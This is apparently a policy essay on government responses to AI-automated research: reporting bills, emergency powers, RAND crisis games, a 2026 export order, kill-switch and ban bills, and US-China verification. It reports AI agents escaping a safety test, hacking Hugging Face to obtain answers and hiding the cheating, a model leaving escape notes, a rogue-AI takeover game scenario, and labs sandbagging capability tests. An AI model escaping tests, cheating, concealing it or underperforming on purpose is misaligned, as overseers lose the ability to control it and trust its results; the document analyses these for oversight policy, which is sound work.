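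Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours and periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover an internal model that shows, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate AI research. That wording could miss the most likely case, in which thousands of agents speed up research because people told them to. If the pace of research doubled steadily, there might never be an incident to report, so the FRONTIER Act's periodic reports would be more useful if they had to estimate how much AI is speeding up research.

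The government would need staff who can understand those reports. IFP proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI. An earlier IFP proposal combined that budget with a staff of 184. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on their evaluation partnership, about $400 million a year combined.

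CAISI could measure acceleration with less than half its staff. Assessing five companies every quarter would take about 12 people working all year, based on the staffing METR needed for its assessment of Anthropic. But they would need access to the data, and IFP considers CAISI's independence and influence more important than its size. It wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. This would remove several of the points where a warning can stop, but a political appointee could still ignore or suppress an unwelcome finding. Sending the same notice to the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees would make that harder.

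Whistleblowers can get evidence to decision-makers without going through the company or its evaluators. SB-53 protects employees who report an activity they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. But faster research is legal, and an engineer who sees it may not know whether it is dangerous. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report, among other things, dangers to national security. Congress could remove more doubt by explicitly protecting employees who tell CAISI that their company has understated how fast its research is accelerating.

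## Moving to emergency footing

An emergency footing can include anything from a standing crisis team to a government takeover of AI projects. The table lists six possible measures in rough order of cost, with estimates of how long the United States would need to put each into effect.

| Measure | Legal power | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standing crisis team | The president's authority over White House staff, plus money from Congress for anything large | Weeks |
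| Tighter security for model weights | Agreements with companies or conditions in government contracts; a new law to compel everyone | Months to years |
| Early use of new models to defend critical infrastructure | Agreements with developers and infrastructure operators | Weeks to give access, months to fix the flaws |
| Control over releases | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though lawyers dispute its reach | Hours |
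| Direction of computing power | Defense Production Act of 1950, probably with a court fight | Weeks to months |
| Takeover of projects | Almost certainly a new law | Months at least |

Most of the cheaper measures are slow, while control over releases can take effect in an afternoon. A government that had prepared nothing would be tempted to use export controls simply because little else would work in time.

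A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If a model speeds up research, a rival could steal its weights and use them to speed up its own work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, IFP's preparedness plan (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and CAISI help draw up common security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Refitting data centres would take much longer than writing the guidelines, which might take months.

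The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets a president put government orders ahead of other orders and allocate scarce goods and services. In March 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators, and the company finished delivering 30,000 of them about five months later. Reassigning chips that are already running should be quicker. But using the Act to stop companies from running research agents, rather than to obtain something the government needs, would stretch the president's authority under it, and the companies could sue.

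Taking over a project without a new law would be riskier still. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court struck down the seizure within eight weeks because Congress had not authorised it. New laws take time even after a shock. The Atomic Energy Act, which gave the government ownership of nuclear materials, became law almost a year after Hiroshima.

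Only the last two measures act directly on automated research. If the government blocks a release, the developer can still use the model in its own laboratory, perhaps with more computing power because it has fewer customers to serve.

Fist and colleagues suggest a milder way of redirecting computing power. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. A company that exceeded that level would get incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, or to spreading existing AI more widely. Fist and colleagues think AI could still improve much faster under such limits than it does today. For now they recommend only preparations that would be worth having even if automated research never becomes dangerous, and that would not create a regulator politicians are likely to misuse.

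### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND expects US policy on advanced AI to develop mostly through crises, because the effects could be enormous but nobody knows what form they will take. So it recommends writing contingency plans now, and runs games called the Day After AGI exercises to find out what those plans should contain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of these exercises.

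Each exercise simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. Ten to 16 players take the officials' roles, and a facilitator plays the National Security Adviser. The exercise lasts two hours, split into two turns, and the crisis usually gets worse in the second.

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, someone has hacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking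 over factories, and their motives are unknown.

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise around Taiwan while asking Beijing for that help, so acting on a wrong guess in the first turn could prevent it from responding correctly in the second.

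Some steps made sense no matter who was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But the players didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Their ideas for attacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They concluded that the United States had neither a plan for such a crisis nor the means to carry one out.

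Automated research could create a similar problem of attribution. If a Chinese company's models suddenly improved, the cause might be automated research, stolen American weights or a larger training run. Theft would be a reason to tighten security at American laboratories, while a larger training run might not justify any emergency measure.

Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, is closer to that situation. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China's leaders have decided on a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

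Players first had to judge whether such claims were true. Even with inside access, METR could give only a wide range when estimating how fast Anthropic was progressing, which is a narrower question. The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

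Games like these expose missing plans well, because players run into the gaps themselves. They can't show how likely a crisis is or which response would work, because the designers decide what happens next. The samples are also small. Only 17 of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs were current or former officials, and one run had a single official among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues say RAND needs many more runs before it can judge which policies are best. They may give future players ready-made plans or better tools for tracing an attack, and comparing those runs with the first four would test more fairly whether planning helps.

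RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. They include ten about people using AI models to create new viruses, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran with 119 participants. Both Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots start with news that would obviously bring the cabinet together. Automated research might produce only a series of rising estimates, and these games don't test whether anyone would call a meeting about those.

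### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it switched off both models for everyone.

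The department issued the order after another company claimed to have found a way around the model's safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. The order had nothing to do with automated research. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. As Anthropic understood it, the other company's method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, which other public models could also do.

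Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, gave a different account to a House committee in July, saying the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with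 employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department often sends these letters to chip companies about specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but this one covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

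The order's main harm was lost access. Fable, which Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", was unavailable for almost three weeks, though older Claude models still worked. People who defend computer networks lost a powerful tool for finding flaws. On 26 June the department let selected partners, including organisations that run critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

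The order also changed how other companies behaved. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch in early July. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. One three-week delay probably does little to reduce a lead of several months, but a similar delay for every new model would add up.

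Most of the evidence points to an improvised response. Kessler acknowledged that the order had not gone through an interagency review, but argued that it didn't need one. Only ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation. When the controls ended, the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credited additional safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser who co-wrote IFP's plan, said there had been "no preparatory work" and called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

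An improvised order can still respond to a real danger. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave officials some basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services. Although highly critical, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that another administration might have done something similar. But nobody had published what finding would justify a withdrawal, so outsiders could not check the decision against a rule. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. A trigger written in advance would have made that suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

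### When agents leave the test

In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents of their own, and that an OpenAI model reportedly left notes for future models on how to escape.

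Politicians reacted faster to the Hugging Face attack than they usually do to capability measurements. Within days, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. An escape is an easier trigger to use than an acceleration because it happens at a particular time, victims can confirm it, and a politician can explain it in a sentence.

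Escapes don't reliably show how fast research is moving. Agents can break out of a badly built test while research continues at its normal speed, and research can speed up without any escape. An escape is better evidence that a company can't control its models, which matters more if those models also do its research. A government therefore needs one trigger for escapes and another for faster research, and they should lead to different first steps. It might order the company to isolate the model after an escape, and to open its records after a suspected acceleration.

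The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and the Secretary would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Violations could cost it up to $20 million a day.

These powers would be of little use against automated research. Faster research is not an incident under the bill, and its definitions might not cover a model that a company kept entirely for its own use. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it didn't apply to the attack that prompted it.

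Setting a better threshold is hard because experts haven't agreed on one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that companies write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The Institute for Security and Technology found that clear thresholds are also missing for recursive self-improvement, and has an initial grant of $875,000 to work on the problem.

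### Who controls the emergency, and when it ends

Emergency powers give a few people control over a valuable technology. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the newest models to the Republican National Committee before an election, but not to the Democrats. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* makes a similar point about the Lieu and Moran bill, which would let the Trump administration decide when to use the kill switch.

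Leaving the companies alone would also concentrate power. Fist and colleagues warn that a company that automated its research could widen the gap between the models it uses internally and those available to everyone else. The Center for American Progress proposes giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, but only with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Those protections would make the power slower to use and would depend on a Congress willing to confront the president.

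Another objection is that declaring an emergency could speed up the race. If the US government declared one because American laboratories were automating research, Chinese officials would learn that their American counterparts thought a breakthrough was near. Some players in Two Moonshots responded to news of a Chinese crash programme by recommending that American AI be accelerated, and Chinese officials might react the same way to an American programme.

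This problem is more serious for some emergency measures than for others. Taking over laboratories or directing chips to a national project would look most like a crash programme. A crisis team attracts little attention, and better security for model weights could even ease the race by making it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing them. Controls on releases raise the opposite worry, that the United States would slow down while China did not.

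Emergencies are also hard to end. Presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. An official who lifts a restriction gets the blame if something then goes wrong, while few people notice the harm from leaving it in place. The Lieu and Moran bill sets no end date for a shutdown order.

An order could instead expire on a fixed date unless officials renewed it and published their reasons. The right period depends on how long it takes to gather evidence. Evaluators can often check a reported way around a model's safeguards within days, so two weeks might have been enough for the June order. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 78 days, so a 30-day order in response to a suspected acceleration would expire before a similar investigation could finish. Officials would probably renew it out of caution. A 90-day order would leave time for one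 investigation.

The order should also specify what a company has to do to get it lifted early. It would be better to require safeguards that the company can put in place than to require research to return to its old pace, because a real acceleration might never reverse and the emergency would then become permanent. For example, the company could be required to prove to outside testers that its weights are secure and that people can stop its research agents.

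### Banning recursive self-improvement

The most restrictive domestic option is to forbid automated research altogether. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that comes close. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

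Casar turned to automated research specifically in November. The day after METR published its estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar then called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the new Congress and thought it might win Republican support.

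The September bill shows how hard such a ban is to write. It mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, and would instead ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Whether METR's doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier and that the bill's sponsors said today's models can automate research. The bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. As a trigger, it is so sensitive that AI companies have already met its condition, and the response would be to outlaw their best models.

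Its supporters might accept that result. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Sanders's argument that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Under a ban, officials also would not have to distinguish a 1.4-fold acceleration from a twofold one. If takeoff could take only months, a law that depends on precise measurements may come too late. But a ban would give up fairly likely medical and economic benefits to avoid a danger whose probability nobody can estimate well. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

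A skinny bill could be more precise. It might allow AI to write code and run experiments, but forbid companies to let AI design and train a successor unless people check each stage. Inspectors could look at the agents' permissions and who approved each training run. The law would also need to define what counts as checking, since people can approve work they don't understand.

Timing is another difficulty. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the first year of the new Congress. Even a popular bill could take months to pass, and an agency would then have to write rules and hire inspectors. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", seems unlikely to sign such a bill.

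According to Roll Call, some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If American laboratories led by six months and stopped, a Chinese laboratory that kept its pace would catch up in six months, and sooner if it was also automating its research. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek agreements with other countries and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Their ban would bind American companies as soon as it took effect, but its value after those six months would depend largely on what China did.

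## Using the signal to start cooperation

An American limit on automated research would be far more useful if China accepted one too. The argument for seeking an agreement at the first signs of acceleration starts with a danger both countries face. If AI systems build their successors with little human supervision, a Chinese company could lose control of them as easily as an American one, and the harm could cross borders within seconds. Neither country can solve the problem by stopping alone, and IFP estimates that American AI models are only about eight months ahead of China's.

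Waiting could make a deal harder. Suppose automated research makes American progress four times as fast while Chinese progress keeps its old pace. After a year, the eight-month lead would grow to 44 months, measured at the old pace. That would give the United States less reason to make concessions and China more reason to fear what is coming. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close", because progress would move faster than normal policymaking.

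But the same signal also makes racing more attractive. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the companies, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that nobody raced.

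Some invented scores show how this works between two countries. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever the other country does, racing scores one point more than holding back, so both race and score 1 each.

Inspections can change the result. If a country that cheats on an agreement gets caught with probability q before the cheating pays off, and its rival then races too, the cheat can expect

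4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q

This is less than 3 when q is above one third, so even fairly weak inspections would be enough. But if signs of a takeoff raise the prize for racing alone from 4 to 10, q has to be above 78 percent. Such signs can therefore make an agreement much harder to enforce as well as more urgent.

The calculation assumes that the winner of the race can control what it builds. If racing alone would probably end in a loss of control, it might be worth only 2, and each country would do better to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Cooperation then depends largely on whether each government believes in the danger and knows that the other does too. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* see distrust as the main obstacle.

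### An employees' letter and a researchers' warning

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures within days.

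The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3 percent) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (2 percent). SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing. An unusual number of the most senior researchers had signed, though most employees had not.

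The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now, and it doesn't specify what would count as too fast, who would decide, or what a company would have to stop doing. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger and that "security measures" would be futile once self-improvement was well under way. Mowshowitz defended the ambiguity because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but it does little to show that they would agree on when to use it.

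In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. But competitors that agree to hold back a product may face antitrust problems, as one of the letter's OpenAI signatories pointed out.

The September warning by Chan, Winter and colleagues is more specific. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. They cite estimates that r, the return to research effort, is 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as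 today within about a year and a half.

They don't claim that this will happen. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, stresses that they list several things that could prevent it, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. They also judge that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose takeoff estimates appear above, are among the authors, so the paper is partly a more prominent group restating earlier work.

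Its requests go well beyond the July letter's. Governments should consider:

- requiring companies to report how far they have automated research
- limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period
- preparing to pause particular research jobs in data centres
- sharing reports of incidents and early-warning signs with other countries
- developing tools to verify agreements.

The authors leave open what the thresholds should be and how far public policy should govern companies' decisions to train and deploy stronger systems. They worry, among other things, that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

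### What pacing would limit

IFP considers the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy, and uses it to mean the mild way of redirecting computing power described earlier. Officials would set a threshold for each dangerous kind of automated research, and a company that passed one would get incentives to move chips and staff to other work. Those chips and staff could go to deployment (serving customers and building new applications) or to work that makes further automation safer, such as research on controlling AI models or better defences against cyberattacks.

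In a simple example, a company uses 60 percent of its chips for automated research and 40 percent for customers, and its software is improving at four times the normal pace. When it passes a threshold, it moves a third of the research chips to customers, which reverses the two shares. If the pace falls in proportion to research computing, software still improves 2.7 times as fast as normal, so pacing in this sense is far from a pause. If additional research partly duplicates existing work, the pace falls by less.

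IFP accepts such fast progress because it sees sudden jumps as the worst danger. Weekly jumps in hacking ability as large as Claude Mythos Preview's would overwhelm defenders, but slower automated research could still bring new medicines and other benefits much sooner than today's pace of research would. IFP also expects that without a plan, a frightened public might demand a cruder policy, such as a ban on new data centres.

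Nobody has set the thresholds, however. IFP wants CAISI to draft them with the companies, and says the present level of automation doesn't yet justify using them. Moving chips from research to serving customers is also an imperfect way to slow research. It brings in revenue that can pay for more chips, which could speed up research later through the investment loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. And a company can move the chips back in minutes, so a rival would have to keep checking.

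### Offers to hold back if others do

Anthropic made the first notable offer in June. In *When AI builds itself*, the essay that reported how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change who was in front, and that a useful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with an agreed trigger, an agreed way to end the pause and someone to settle disputes.

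This commits Anthropic to very little for now, because nobody can yet meet the condition. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations treats the proposal as arms control and argues that Anthropic understated the barriers. Still, a conditional promise has some value. If every leading company made one, a government trying to negotiate a limit would at least know that its own industry wasn't united against it.

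In September, OpenAI's top scientist, Pachocki, also called for "extreme caution" and expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would rise over time, but that a company would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one.

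A limit on ability needs a unit. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure appeals to people who have seen benchmarks saturate, because a model's score can keep improving until it nears the limit of how predictable the text is. It also takes little computation.

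Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is particularly relevant to automated research, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A company near its perplexity limit could use its chips for that kind of training and produce a model that is better at research but still within the limit.

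Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a limit would also give them a reason to make their models look weak. They could submit a version tuned in a way that worsens its text prediction, so inspectors would need to have access to the original model and choose the test passages themselves. Even an accurate score would measure a model's ability, not how much research a company has handed over to it. Perplexity might serve as one measure among several, but the criticism is strong enough to rule it out as the only one.

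On the day OpenAI made its proposal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

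| Offer | Who would hold back | What would change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | A slowdown or temporary pause | No way to verify it |
| OpenAI, November | Laboratories that agree | Ability capped until safeguards are adequate | No reliable unit |
| Manchester Compact, November | Governments, through the G20 | Oversight, disclosure and checks | No stated limit on speed |

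The compact would be the easiest for many countries to accept, because it would require the least of them. It could produce the disclosure rules that a stricter agreement would need. But if the first superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, G20 members would still be negotiating principles at that point.

### Why verification has to come before the trigger

Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that anyone who continues them in secret stands to gain a lot. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on complex technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build.

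IFP describes four ways to check what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets:

1. Meters attached to existing equipment record a few signals, such as power use, from which inspectors can infer the type of work.
2. Secure mechanisms inside the chips confirm particular claims about how somebody has used them.
3. An automatic system reruns a small random sample of jobs to see whether they match what the owner declared.
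4. A trusted AI system examines the confidential material, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

None of these is mature. By what IFP calls an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them.

Each method has gaps. Rerunning a random sample of jobs can only catch violations among declared jobs, so a country that ran its forbidden research in an unreported data centre would pass every check. If one declared job in a hundred breaks the rules, rerunning 300 would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, compared with 78 percent in the earlier example. Meters may have trouble distinguishing automated research from ordinary commercial use. Training a model and running one can produce different patterns of power use, but a research agent and a customer's coding agent are both models being run. Washington and Beijing would both need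 to trust the AI inspector, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

Finding hidden sites is a job for intelligence agencies. IFP suggests using satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted messages and records of chip sales. The search also has to cover other countries, because both sides use a lot of computing power abroad. The White House has asserted that a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips that it accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

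Cooperation therefore has the longest response lead time of the three changes in posture. The June export order took effect within hours, and a government can set up a crisis team in weeks. In the earlier example, an alarm at a 16-hour time horizon gave 436 days of warning at the current doubling time and 218 if the doubling time halved. If a verification system takes two years to develop, test and install, which may be optimistic, work on it would have to start 294 days before the alarm in the slower case and 512 days before it in the faster one. The alarm would have sounded in April 2026, so the work would have had to begin by June 2025 in the slower case or November 2024 in the faster one.

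Here is how the main requirements stood in early December 2026:

| Requirement | State |
|---|---|
| Enforcing a limit at home | Possibly feasible now through legal action, but a new limit would need a legal basis |
| Outside access to laboratories | Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, which wouldn't satisfy a rival government |
| Warnings between governments | The US and China have agreed on a channel, but its procedures are not public |
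| Finding large data centres | Intelligence agencies have methods, but IFP wants them to give the task more priority |
| Checking what chips are doing | Immature |
| Thresholds for dangerous research | Not agreed |
| Rules for starting, ending and judging a pause | Not agreed |

A government that needed an agreement immediately could still use crude methods, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. These are easier to check than a limit on one kind of research, but they would also stop useful work. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

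To shorten the wait, IFP proposes that CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to build clusters of advanced chips where researchers could test verification devices and try to break them. An ideal cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, too much for most university laboratories but very little for the leading companies. In one proposed competition, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The results would give negotiators a realistic estimate of q, the chance of getting caught.

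Project Vela is a good precedent for doing the technical work early. The Pentagon's research agency ran it to detect Soviet violations of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Governments can develop verification tools without committing to an agreement, and companies could use the same tools to prove to customers or regulators how they handle sensitive data. Of all the preparations for cooperation, this is arguably the one most worth starting while the evidence is still weak.

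### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue.

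Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

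After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". China's account was short and added little detail, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*.

Chinese officials have worried publicly about AI, though often about different dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that it could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power and the country's political stability (The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026)). The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) said that China had rebuffed American "fearmongering" about human extinction, and it dismissed "pace the frontier"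 as a hollow phrase. But a news report in that paper, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

The clearest Chinese statement about self-improving AI came four days before Trump's remark about guardrails. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI with goals people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, thinks no Chinese publication of such standing has used stronger words about this danger. The warning may be only the journal's view, though, and it didn't call for slowing down.

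Chinese companies are pursuing the same technology. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may see automated research mainly as a way to catch up, and an American warning about losing control might sound to them like an attempt to keep them behind.

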